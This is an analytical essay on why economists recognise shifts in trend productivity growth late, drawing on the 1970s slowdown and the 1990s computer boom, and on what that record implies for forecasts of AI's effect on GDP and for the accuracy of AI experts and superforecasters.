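Schuh's analysis suggests that forecasters could have avoided about half of their GDP growth error with information they already had. For decades they had tended to underestimate growth when inflation and interest rates were unusually low, as they were in the late 1990s. Correcting for this habit would have removed 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points of an average error of 1.9. Schuh suggests that the rest, up to one point, may be due to the rise in trend productivity growth, which forecasters didn't know about.

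Productivity forecasts up to 1997 were wrong mostly because of flawed statistics, but forecasters were to blame for taking another year or two to recognize the boom.

### Who got it right?

Alan Greenspan, chair of the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, is the famous exception. Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, follow his thinking through the transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings. In August 1992 the Fed's staff put trend productivity growth at 1 percent a year. That December Greenspan suggested that the trend might have risen because firms finally had the software to use their computers. By December 1995 he was calling the productivity data "lousy". He cited research on electric motors, which had raised productivity only after firms reorganised around them.

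Greenspan relied on conversations with business leaders and on company profits, which were rising quickly while prices rose slowly. That combination is hard to explain unless firms are producing more per hour. In 1996 he also asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to break down the official productivity data by type of business. They found that productivity in unincorporated service businesses had apparently fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people found believable.

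The problem was probably in the price data. Suppose a law firm's billings rise 5 percent in a year and statisticians estimate that legal fees also rose 5 percent. They will conclude that the firm's output did not change. If fees really rose only 3 percent, output grew by about 2 percent, and none of that growth appears in the statistics.

Greenspan used the study to argue against raising interest rates, and in September 1996 the policy committee agreed to wait (Fortune, 2026). The Fed's staff gradually came to share his view. In February 1998 they wrote that computer investment "may finally be translating" into faster productivity growth, and in May 1998 they raised their estimate of its trend rate to 1.5 percent. Inflation stayed low, and later revisions to the data supported Greenspan's view.

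How much credit he deserves as a forecaster is less clear. He was right but early. In March 1993 he told the committee that productivity was picking up and that he suspected the gain was "basically real", but three weak years followed. He never gave a number or a probability, so nobody can score his accuracy. His argument about bad price data also had a gap. A constant error in measuring services would make growth look too low in every decade, so it would not show that growth had recently sped up.

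Singling out Greenspan as the forecaster who got it right is also a judgment made in hindsight. In 1992 David Stockton, a senior Fed economist, warned him that people had made the same mistake a decade earlier, when many wrongly thought that trend productivity growth had risen to 2 percent or more after the recession of the early 1980s. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chair from 1994 to 1996, put trend growth at 1.1 percent in 1997 and thought Greenspan was wrong. He now says that Greenspan saw something real before it showed up in the data. When Fortune (2026) raised the question of luck, Blinder compared Greenspan to the baseball player Joe DiMaggio, who surely had some luck in hitting safely in 56 straight games.

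Greenspan's case is some evidence that a well-informed person with good reasons to distrust the data can beat the consensus, but much weaker evidence that the next person to make this claim will be right. Even the Fed gave his view only partial weight. It left rates unchanged in 1996 instead of cutting them, and it raised them by a quarter of a point in March 1997.

Growth accountants, who split output growth into the contributions of each input, are also often credited with understanding the boom. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Fed economists, estimated in 1994 that computers had added 0.21 percentage points a year to output growth in 1980–1992. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh found 0.15 points for 1985–1992. Both pairs concluded that computers mattered little, which was correct at the time because computers made up less than 1 percent of the cost of capital and labour.

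The same four economists repeated the exercise in 2000 and got much higher estimates. Oliner and Sichel found that the use of computers, software and communications equipment had added 0.96 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1996–1999, and that faster progress in making the equipment had added another 0.49. Together these accounted for nearly 60 percent of productivity growth. Jorgenson and Stiroh's figure for 1995–1998 was 55 percent. Part of the increase came from counting software, but most of it came from falling prices and a surge of investment.

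This work changed minds because it gave a reason to think the boom would last. Equipment stays in place after a business cycle ends, and chip prices were still falling. But the explanation came about four years after the boom began. Growth accounting measures what an input has already contributed, and in 1995 nobody had the later investment figures it required.

### Who overshot?

The most vocal optimists of the 1990s are hard to judge because they gave no growth rate to check. *Business Week* called information technology "transcendent" in 1997, and a year later the writer Kevin Kelly predicted a "tectonic upheaval". They were right that something large was happening, and they said so years before the official forecasters did.

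Forecasters who published numbers later overestimated productivity growth. CBO's ten-year forecast reached 2.7 percent in January 2001, more than double its forecast of four years before. The latest data then showed growth of 4.4 percent for 2000, which statisticians have since revised to less than 3 percent. Forecasters had missed the start of the boom partly because early estimates of growth were too low, and by 2001 the early estimates were too high.

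In January 1997 CBO projected a federal deficit of $278 billion for 2007. In January 2001 it projected a surplus of $573 billion for the same year, and Jorgenson and colleagues attribute much of the change to faster productivity growth. The government ran a deficit in 2007. Tax cuts, wars and a recession explain some of that, but when Congress debated its choices in 2001, it assumed the boom would last.

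Forecasters also missed the end of the investment boom. In February 2001 the SPF expected business investment to rise 4.5 percent over the year, but it fell 9.4 percent. Even the ten gloomiest members of the Blue Chip panel expected, on average, that GDP would grow 1.2 percent in 2001, but it hardly grew. Krane notes that forecasters had raised their estimates of long-run growth at about the time the economy began to weaken.

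Productivity held up well in the recession and grew very fast in 2002 and 2003, which made the high forecasts look safe. By 2004 the SPF's ten-year forecast was 2.5 percent, but Kishor reports that productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year over the following decade. The economist Brad DeLong (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2014) gave one reading of the data in which a slowdown as large as that of the 1970s began in 2005, so the 2008 financial crisis did not cause it.

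The experts on the boom did no better at predicting its end. In February 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues projected productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year for the next decade, with a pessimistic scenario of 1.4 and an optimistic one of 3.0. They saw little evidence that the economy would return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s. It did, with productivity growing at about the rate in their pessimistic scenario. Robert Gordon, the best-known sceptic, had argued in 2004 that much of the boom came from one-off events, such as the invention of the internet and spending to prepare computers for the year 2000. But his estimate of trend productivity growth had risen along with other economists', from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.5 in 2003.

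### The slowdown after 1973

Forecasters had also been slow to recognize the productivity slowdown a generation earlier. Productivity grew by about 3 percent a year until the mid-1960s and by about 1.5 percent in the 1970s, and economists usually date the break to 1973. Edge and colleagues collected the forecasts of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the only long series from that period. The CEA expected trend growth of 2.8 percent in 1970, 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979, so it took about six years after the break to accept the full size of the slowdown. Academic economists were no quicker, reaching a consensus only in the late 1970s.

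Once the CEA had caught up, its 1979 forecast of 1.5 percent was close to the average for the next fifteen years, but the SPF's 2004 forecast of 2.5 percent was out of date almost immediately. How useful a late correction is depends on how long the new trend lasts, which nobody knows when making the correction.

### What carries over to AI

The size of the forecasters' error is the lesson that applies best to AI. The breaks around 1973, 1995 and 2005 each changed trend productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, so economists who are as wrong about AI as they were about computers will be wrong by about a point a year. That is a large error for a pension fund, but it is much smaller than the error if AI raised growth to 10 percent. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast 2.5 percent, so they would be wrong by 7.5 points, at least five times the change at any of these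 breaks.

Those economists' forecasts already allow for a repeat of the 1990s boom. GDP grew 3.9 percent a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 2000, according to the data Krane used, and the top of the median economist's 80 percent interval for 2025–2029 is slightly higher, at 4.0 percent. Three breaks in fifty years are too few to rule out a bigger one, particularly if AI speeds up research in a way that computers did not. But the case for double-digit growth has to rest on arguments like the one about research, because the forecasters' record of missing breaks doesn't support it.

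Two of the three breaks in the productivity trend were slowdowns, and forecasters were too optimistic about both. Someone who adds a percentage point to every AI forecast because economists missed the 1990s boom is ignoring those two cases.

Forecasters also have a different starting point today than in 1996, when they expected no boom and the published data showed none. Productivity is already growing at nearly 2 percent, and the SPF and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey have raised their forecasts partly because of AI. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) points out that business leaders take an AI surge for granted more than they did the 1990s boom, and that investment and asset prices reflect this. Forecasts therefore already include part of any AI boom, which leaves more room for growth to fall short of them.

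The Fed's current chair, Kevin Warsh, has argued in a speech, much as Greenspan did, that AI may speed up the creation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber 2026) reports that he also warned that share prices could fall and the economy could slow if AI investments disappoint. The 2001 recession is a precedent for both, since investment collapsed that year while productivity kept growing. A forecaster could be right about AI's effect on productivity and still greatly overestimate GDP for a year or two.

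Early productivity data, such as the first estimate for 2027, will be weak evidence for or against an AI boom. The first ten official estimates of productivity growth in 1996 had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, slightly more than the half point that the economists in Karger and colleagues' study seem to expect AI to add to growth each year. Kishor adds that AI's gains may come first in services that are hard to measure, so the statistics could lag further behind than they did in the 1990s.

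A technology's measured effect can be small at first and grow later. Computers added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth through the 1980s and about a full point in the late 1990s, once firms had bought enough of them. This is a reason to be careful with low estimates of AI's effect that are based on how much firms use it today.

But productivity gains can take years to arrive. Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, eight years before the boom began. A forecaster who agreed with the optimists that year and added a percentage point to her productivity forecast would have been right about the technology, but her forecasts would have been too high, on average, until 1995.

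## Why are changes in trend growth recognised late?

Forecasters recognise changes in trend growth late mainly because productivity growth varies from year to year by as much as the trend shifts in a structural break. Even an ideal forecaster with accurate data would need most of a decade to be sure of a one-percentage-point change in the trend. Early data that were later revised hid the 1990s boom and made the change harder to recognise, and forecasters' habits and incentives probably added some delay.

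### How long does a one-point change take to show?

Suppose trend productivity growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, and yearly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Average growth over n years then has a standard error of 1.5 divided by the square root of n. After four years the standard error is 0.75, so the rise is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The rise reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold, after nine years, and the productivity boom that began around 1995 lasted only about ten.

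Nine years is optimistic because it assumes that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly. If she estimated it from 20 years of data, she would need about 17 years of the new trend. Even if she knows the old trend exactly, after nine years she has only an even chance of seeing average growth at least two standard errors above it, because random variation can hide a real rise.

The general rule is

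years needed = (2 × yearly variation ÷ size of the change)²

A half-point rise in trend growth, roughly what the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey seem to expect from AI, would take 36 years to detect, while a three-point rise would take one year. Forecasters could therefore miss a moderate AI boom for a long time, but if growth jumped to 10 percent, everyone would know within a year or so.

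The 1.5-point variation is an assumption. Edge and colleagues put the standard deviation of productivity growth at about the size of the breaks of the 1970s and 1990s, and at that ratio a break takes only four years to show. But they also ran a standard test for a single break on data up to 2003, and it gave a p-value of about 10 percent for nonfarm productivity. If there had been no break at all, the data would have looked that uneven about one time in ten. (Two breaks in opposite directions partly hide each other in such a test, and the p-value for the whole business sector was about 1 percent.)

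### How fast should a forecaster learn?

A forecaster doesn't have to wait until she is sure. She can move her estimate a little each year, and the Kalman filter, a standard tool in engineering and statistics, gives the best size for the step under two assumptions. One is that each year's growth equals the trend plus random noise. The other is that the trend itself drifts by a small random amount each year. The update rule is

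new estimate = old estimate + λ × (this year's growth − old estimate)

The number λ, called the gain, is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as a change in the trend. It depends only on φ, the variance of the trend's yearly drift divided by the variance of the noise:

λ = (φ / 2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

If φ is 0.01, the square root is 20.02 and the gain is 0.005 × 19.02, or about 0.095. With this φ and noise of 1.5 points, the trend typically drifts 0.15 points in a year and 0.75 points over 25 years.

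If the trend then jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 percent and growth is exactly 2.5 percent every year, the best estimate rises to 1.60 percent after one year, 1.68 after two and 1.89 after five. By then the forecaster has recognised 39 percent of the change. Recognising half takes about seven years in total.

With a higher gain, she would recognise the change sooner, but her estimate would also respond more to noise. The table compares the gain of 0.095 with three that Edge and colleagues tried. The last column shows the typical error in the estimate when the trend has not changed.

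| Gain | Share recognised after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Typical false movement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 8% | 33% | 56% | 0.30 |
| 0.095 | 10% | 39% | 63% | 0.34 |
| 0.115 | 12% | 46% | 71% | 0.37 |
| 0.219 | 22% | 71% | 92% | 0.53 |

Nobody knows the right gain precisely. Edge and colleagues took 0.115 as their benchmark from an earlier estimate by James Stock and Mark Watson, while other work gave 0.219, and in one study the 90 percent confidence interval included zero. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes that economists found very different accounts of long-run growth plausible within a short time. It suggests that the trend changes often, is hard to identify, or both. The difference matters to forecasters because frequent changes in the trend call for a high gain, while noisy data call for a low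 one.

### Were the forecasters of the 1990s too slow?

Edge and colleagues ran the filter on only the productivity figures available to economists each January. With the benchmark gain, its estimate of trend growth rose by 0.8 percentage points between 1995 and 2001, while the SPF's mean forecast rose by 0.9. Both fell in 1997 and 2002 and rose in 1998, 2003 and 2004. A gain of about 0.10 matched the SPF best. The filter also fitted the 1970s reasonably well, estimating 1.7 percent in 1979 against the CEA's 1.5.

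So forecasters behaved much as the benchmark filter would. That doesn't prove they were right to, but a filter that adjusted faster would have done worse with the data available at the time. A faster filter, with a gain of 0.219, put trend growth at 0.8 percent in January 1997, when the published figures showed a slowdown, and growth over the next decade was at least 2.1 percent. In January 2004 it put the trend at 3.2 percent, just before a decade of 1.3 percent growth. The benchmark filter's estimates of 1.0 and 2.6 percent were also wrong, but by less.

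Late recognition may also have made the GDP forecasts worse than the productivity forecasts. In Edge and colleagues' simulated economy, employment and investment fall sharply if people recognise a rise in trend growth at once, but boom for years if they learn about it gradually. An unrecognised productivity boom can therefore bring extra hours and investment that forecasters also fail to expect.

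The defence covers only forecasters who looked only at productivity, and other evidence was available. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, also used consumption and workers' pay. Growth theory implies that both rise with productivity in the long run, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to be a change in the trend. Kahn and Rich's regime-switching model assumes that the economy is always in a state of either high or low trend growth, and calculates the probability of each. They found striking evidence of a switch to low growth in the early 1970s and back to high growth in the mid-1990s, but the productivity data alone did not provide enough evidence for either switch.

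Suppose a forecaster using a simple version of such a model gives a 10 percent chance that the trend has risen from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, and growth is then 2.5 percent every year. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around its trend, each such year is 1.25 times as likely under the high trend as under the low one. Her odds are therefore multiplied by 1.25 each year, and her probability reaches 25 percent after five years and 51 percent after ten. If she had started at 30 percent, perhaps because she found the case for AI persuasive, she would reach 57 percent after five. These figures ignore the chance that the trend switches back in the meantime. With data this noisy, the starting belief matters about as much as several years of evidence.

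A change in trend growth is easier to identify in hindsight. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, reported in 2006 that their model could detect a change within a year or two. At the time, the model indicated that trend productivity growth was still strong despite some recent weak data, but economists now usually date the end of the boom to about 2005. This is only one miss, but it came in the model's first real test. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reran a similar model using data only up to 1997. The estimated probability of high growth was rising but still far from 100%, even though the model used revised figures that nobody had in 1997.

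A forecaster in 1996 could not have known which extra data series to trust, so she could not have recognised the change much faster than the slow filter did. Only the delay in 1998 and 1999 looks avoidable.

### Underreaction, overreaction and incentives

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a test of whether forecasters respond fully to news. If they do, the size of their latest revision should not help to predict their next error. The test fits the equation

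outcome − forecast = constant + b × latest revision of the forecast

A positive b means that the forecast moved in the right direction but not far enough. For the SPF's average inflation forecasts, b was about 1.2, so when the panel raised its forecast by half a point, inflation was on average about 0.6 points above the new forecast.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the same test to individual forecasters and mostly found the opposite, that a forecaster who raised her forecast had usually raised it too far. The two results are compatible if forecasters have different information. Suppose the combined evidence of ten forecasters would justify raising a forecast by 1 point, but each one's share justifies only 0.3. If each overreacts and raises her forecast by 0.4, the average also rises by 0.4, much less than the 1 point the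 combined evidence justifies.

However, a positive b can appear even when forecasters use their information correctly. The ideal learner in the example above raises her estimate every year after the break, to 1.60, 1.68 and 1.76, and each estimate is still too low. In a sample with one large break, she would seem to underreact. The forecasts in both studies were also only for about a year ahead, and there are too few ten-year productivity forecasts to repeat the test on them.

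If forecasters behave the same way with AI, a consensus such as the SPF's will lag behind the evidence, and a recent upward revision is a weak reason to expect another. Individual forecasters will instead tend to overreact to news such as an impressive new model or one strong quarter of productivity data, so a striking forecast from one person deserves a discount that the panel's median does not.

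Incentives can push forecasters toward the consensus or away from it. A bank economist risks her reputation less by being wrong along with everyone else than by being wrong alone, so she has a reason to stay near the consensus. Publicity can reward the opposite, and Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that forecasters whose firms benefit most from it strayed furthest from the consensus. For AI, the first incentive would make professional forecasts cluster too tightly around 2 to 2.5 percent, and the second would fill the news with double-digit forecasts. The SPF publishes individual answers without names, which weakens both incentives.

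### Is a break visible now?

US productivity growth has clearly been faster in recent years, but not for long enough to establish a new trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6 percent. One quarter should move a forecast very little. Edge and colleagues' benchmark is equivalent to revising the trend estimate each quarter by 3 percent of the gap between that quarter's growth and the estimate, so a forecaster who put the trend at 1.8 percent would raise it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

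Longer averages are more informative. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. With the assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points in yearly growth, the 0.8-point increase from the 2007–2019 rate, averaged over nearly seven years, is 1.4 standard errors, or 1.1 after allowing for uncertainty about the earlier average. The San Francisco Fed's model gives a 57 percent probability, based on labour productivity, that the economy was in a high-growth state at the end of 2025, but a 21 percent probability based on TFP.

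Investment explains much of that difference. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports that business output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. More capital, and more intensive use of capital and workers, accounted for 1.3 percentage points of that growth. Total factor productivity grew 0.7 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent in 2005–2022 and 2 percent in 1996–2004. Most of the pickup could fade if firms added equipment more slowly.

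The SPF panel does not seem to have been slow this time. After three years of 2.5 percent growth, a filter with a gain of 0.095 would have raised the panel's early-2023 forecast from 1.3 percent to about 1.6, but the panel raised it to 1.8. This rough comparison suggests that the forecasters reacted to more than the productivity data, and expectations about AI are the obvious candidate.

The evidence that AI caused the pickup is weaker. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think it likely that AI will eventually have large and persistent effects on productivity. They completed most of the analysis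 in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

If AI were already raising productivity, the industries that use it most should be pulling ahead. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI and found fairly steady productivity trends in all three. The more exposed industries do grow faster, but possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024–2025 with that in 2006–2019. Professional services, a heavy user of AI, contributed more than before, but information, finance and education did not.

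However, the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. This conflicts with Li's result for the same sector, possibly because the two use different periods and measures. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains seen in experiments were not yet visible in national data, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. The revision is stronger evidence of faster productivity growth than of AI's role in it.

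### Could unmeasured investment be hiding the gains?

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that official figures understate a new technology's benefits at first and overstate them later. Firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work to use the technology well, but statisticians do not count most of this investment as output.

A firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to rebuild its processes around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops 10 percent, although the firm has gained something of value. When the work is done, the same 100 workers produce 110 units. Measured productivity has followed a J-shaped path, and its 22 percent rise from the low point overstates the true gain of 10 percent.

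Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment tied to computers and software would make TFP in 2017 about 16 percent higher than the official figure. Soto and colleagues agree that measured gains from such technologies have historically come years after the investment. The San Francisco Fed's economists point out that today's gap between labour productivity and TFP resembles the one that opened in mid-1996, early in the last boom.

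The argument has weaknesses as an explanation of the current data. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing, because a constant amount lowers measured output equally every year. To lower measured growth by half a percentage point a year, it would have to rise each year by half a percent of GDP, or about $155 billion. After three years, firms would be spending about $470 billion a year more than at the start on retraining and reorganisation alone, close to the planned increase in the largest cloud companies' capital spending. That is hard to reconcile with Carollo and colleagues' finding that most firms barely use AI.

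The 16 percent estimate also depends on share prices. The method infers hidden investment from the gap between a firm's market value and the value of its measured assets, but that gap may instead reflect market power or expected profits that never arrive. With AI shares as high as they are, the same method could now greatly overstate hidden investment.

Weak productivity figures are also hard to interpret because they fit both the J-curve and a technology that does little. When the impressive AI systems were ones that recognised images and speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* was already contrasting rapid progress in AI with disappointing productivity. Without a date by which the gains should appear, the J-curve argument can be used to explain away any number of bad years.

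The J-curve is still a good reason not to cut a forecast much in response to TFP growth of only 0.7 percent. The filter treats every year's figure as accurate on average, but the figures may be too low in the early years of a new technology and too high later, when firms draw on investment that nobody counted. A forecaster who took growth in those later years for the new trend would repeat the mistake of 2004.

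## Do AI experts and superforecasters have a better record?

AI experts and superforecasters have a better forecasting record than the public, but neither group has clearly beaten the other. Both have underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters have done so by more. Neither has a track record of forecasting AI's effect on GDP. Misjudging AI progress would cause a large error in a GDP forecast only if very capable AI would raise growth a lot, which most economists don't expect.

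### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in one of the threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

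Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The largest gap between any two groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, and a typical one would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

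Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

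Both groups did badly on AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
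| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' average logarithmic score on these four questions is −1.6, compared with −2.6 for the superforecasters, which means the experts typically gave the actual outcome nearly three times as much probability. But the four outcomes happened mostly because language models improved faster than people expected, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

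The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also forecast that machines would capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 320,000. The machines captured 10,000.

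Specialists in both AI and hydrogen expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts less wrong for AI but more wrong for hydrogen, so some of the AI experts' advantage may come from optimism about technology in their own field.

The climate questions are also more like the GDP question, because the price of hydrogen, like AI's effect on GDP, depends on factories, investors and customers rather than on a model alone, as a benchmark score does. Someone who wants to raise every growth forecast because forecasters underestimated AI benchmarks should also consider how much they overestimated the spread of new physical technology.

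The tournament provides little evidence about who is right on long-run questions. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks up to 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* had already warned that there was limited evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to AI or to long-range forecasts, and noted that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

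### Have forecasters caught up with AI?

Forecasters have raised their expectations since 2022, but AI progress has kept exceeding their near-term forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from LEAP, the institute's monthly panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, superforecasters and the public.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

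The miss is real but smaller than the score suggests. A reader's comment on the post points out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With only 15 problems, a score of 33 percent has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

Another question asked about the longest software task that an AI system can complete 80 percent of the time, as estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The best system's limit was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos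 model. In less than three weeks, the limit had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert had forecast over eight months.

The same survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10 and puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the groups halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. Most forecasts changed by one level or less, but about 15 percent of respondents raised theirs by more than one level and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level.

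AI has also improved a lot since Karger and colleagues' survey closed in February 2026. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. A project typically took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* by the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent in November.

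Some of this rise comes from how the models were tested. In the July test, a second AI agent reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. Anthropic's model could also spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for its rivals. An employer wouldn't care about the difference, since $150 is a quarter of the projects' average price of about $600.

This index bears on the scenarios in Karger and colleagues' survey, although the economists surveyed did not forecast it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day by the end of 2030. Four years before that date, AI completes two-fifths of the index's freelance projects, most of which take longer than a day, although few are software jobs. The economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, which now looks too high for office work, but slow progress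 in robotics could still make that scenario the best match overall.

Success on freelance projects also doesn't mean AI can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its own staff. The two best models roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, but their average grades on the real tasks were 17 points apart. If benchmarks predict usefulness on the job this loosely, a forecaster can be badly wrong about benchmarks and still roughly right about productivity.

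### Do errors about AI become errors about GDP?

By the economists' own figures, errors about AI progress have only a modest effect on their growth forecasts. An economist certain of rapid progress would have forecast only about 0.8 percentage points more growth in 2025–2029 and one point more in the late 2040s. Anyone who expects a much larger effect disagrees with the economists about economics, not just about AI.

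Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, argues that most of the disagreement is about AI itself. He collected 14 published estimates of AI's effect on annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Many of the low estimates assume AI much like today's. Acemoglu, a team at the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all assume that only 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI are worth automating. One of the high estimates, 18 percent growth a year, assumes that AI can do all work within 20 years.

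Ege Erdil, who led the work on the model behind the 30 percent figure, has said that he doesn't expect such growth in the next ten years. Published estimates can therefore differ enormously even if the economists behind them would agree about what a given AI system would do.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of their respondents' forecasts. Their method can be pictured as repeated random draws. Each draw picks a scenario using the economists' average probabilities, then an economist, favoring those who thought that scenario likely, and finally a growth rate from that economist's range for the scenario. The results vary for four reasons.

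| Why the drawn growth rates for 2025–2029 differ | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Only the 16.1 and 0.3 percent figures measure disagreement between people. By that measure, economists disagree roughly 50 times as much about AI's economic effects as about AI progress.

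The 0.3 percent comes from a short formula, which follows from the derivation in the paper's appendix:

disagreement about AI = variance of the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario × (gap in average growth between the rapid scenario and the others)²

The published figures imply that the economists' probabilities typically differ from their average by about 8 percentage points and that the gap in growth is about 1 point. The formula then gives 0.08² × 1² = 0.0064, which is 0.3 percent of the total variance of 1.49², or 2.2.

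Disagreement about AI therefore accounts for little of the variance, largely because the economists expect similar growth in every scenario. If they expected rapid progress to add 7 or 8 points to growth, the same spread of probabilities would matter as much as all their disagreement about economics does now. The appendix gives an invented example of this. One forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth in it, while another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect about 2 percent growth otherwise. Disagreement about AI then accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about economics for 3.1 percent.

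### Does the result survive a closer look?

The way Karger and colleagues divided the future into scenarios favours their conclusion. They asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only in the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one. But the economists disagree most about how likely the slow scenario is. A quarter of them put it at 16.8 percent or less, and another quarter at 60 percent or more. When a pessimist about AI and an optimist give different growth forecasts for the merged scenario, the method counts the difference as disagreement about economics.

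When the three scenarios are kept separate, disagreement about AI accounts for about 2 percent of the variance rather than 0.3 percent. This is a rough correction based on the economists' median growth forecast for each scenario. The share left for disagreement about economics is still far larger.

The analysis also leaves out respondents whose answers were inconsistent, for example because they gave a high chance to a rapid scenario with very different growth but a narrow range for growth overall. These may be the people for whom the scenarios matter most. This removed 7 percent of the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 and 22 percent of the AI experts'.

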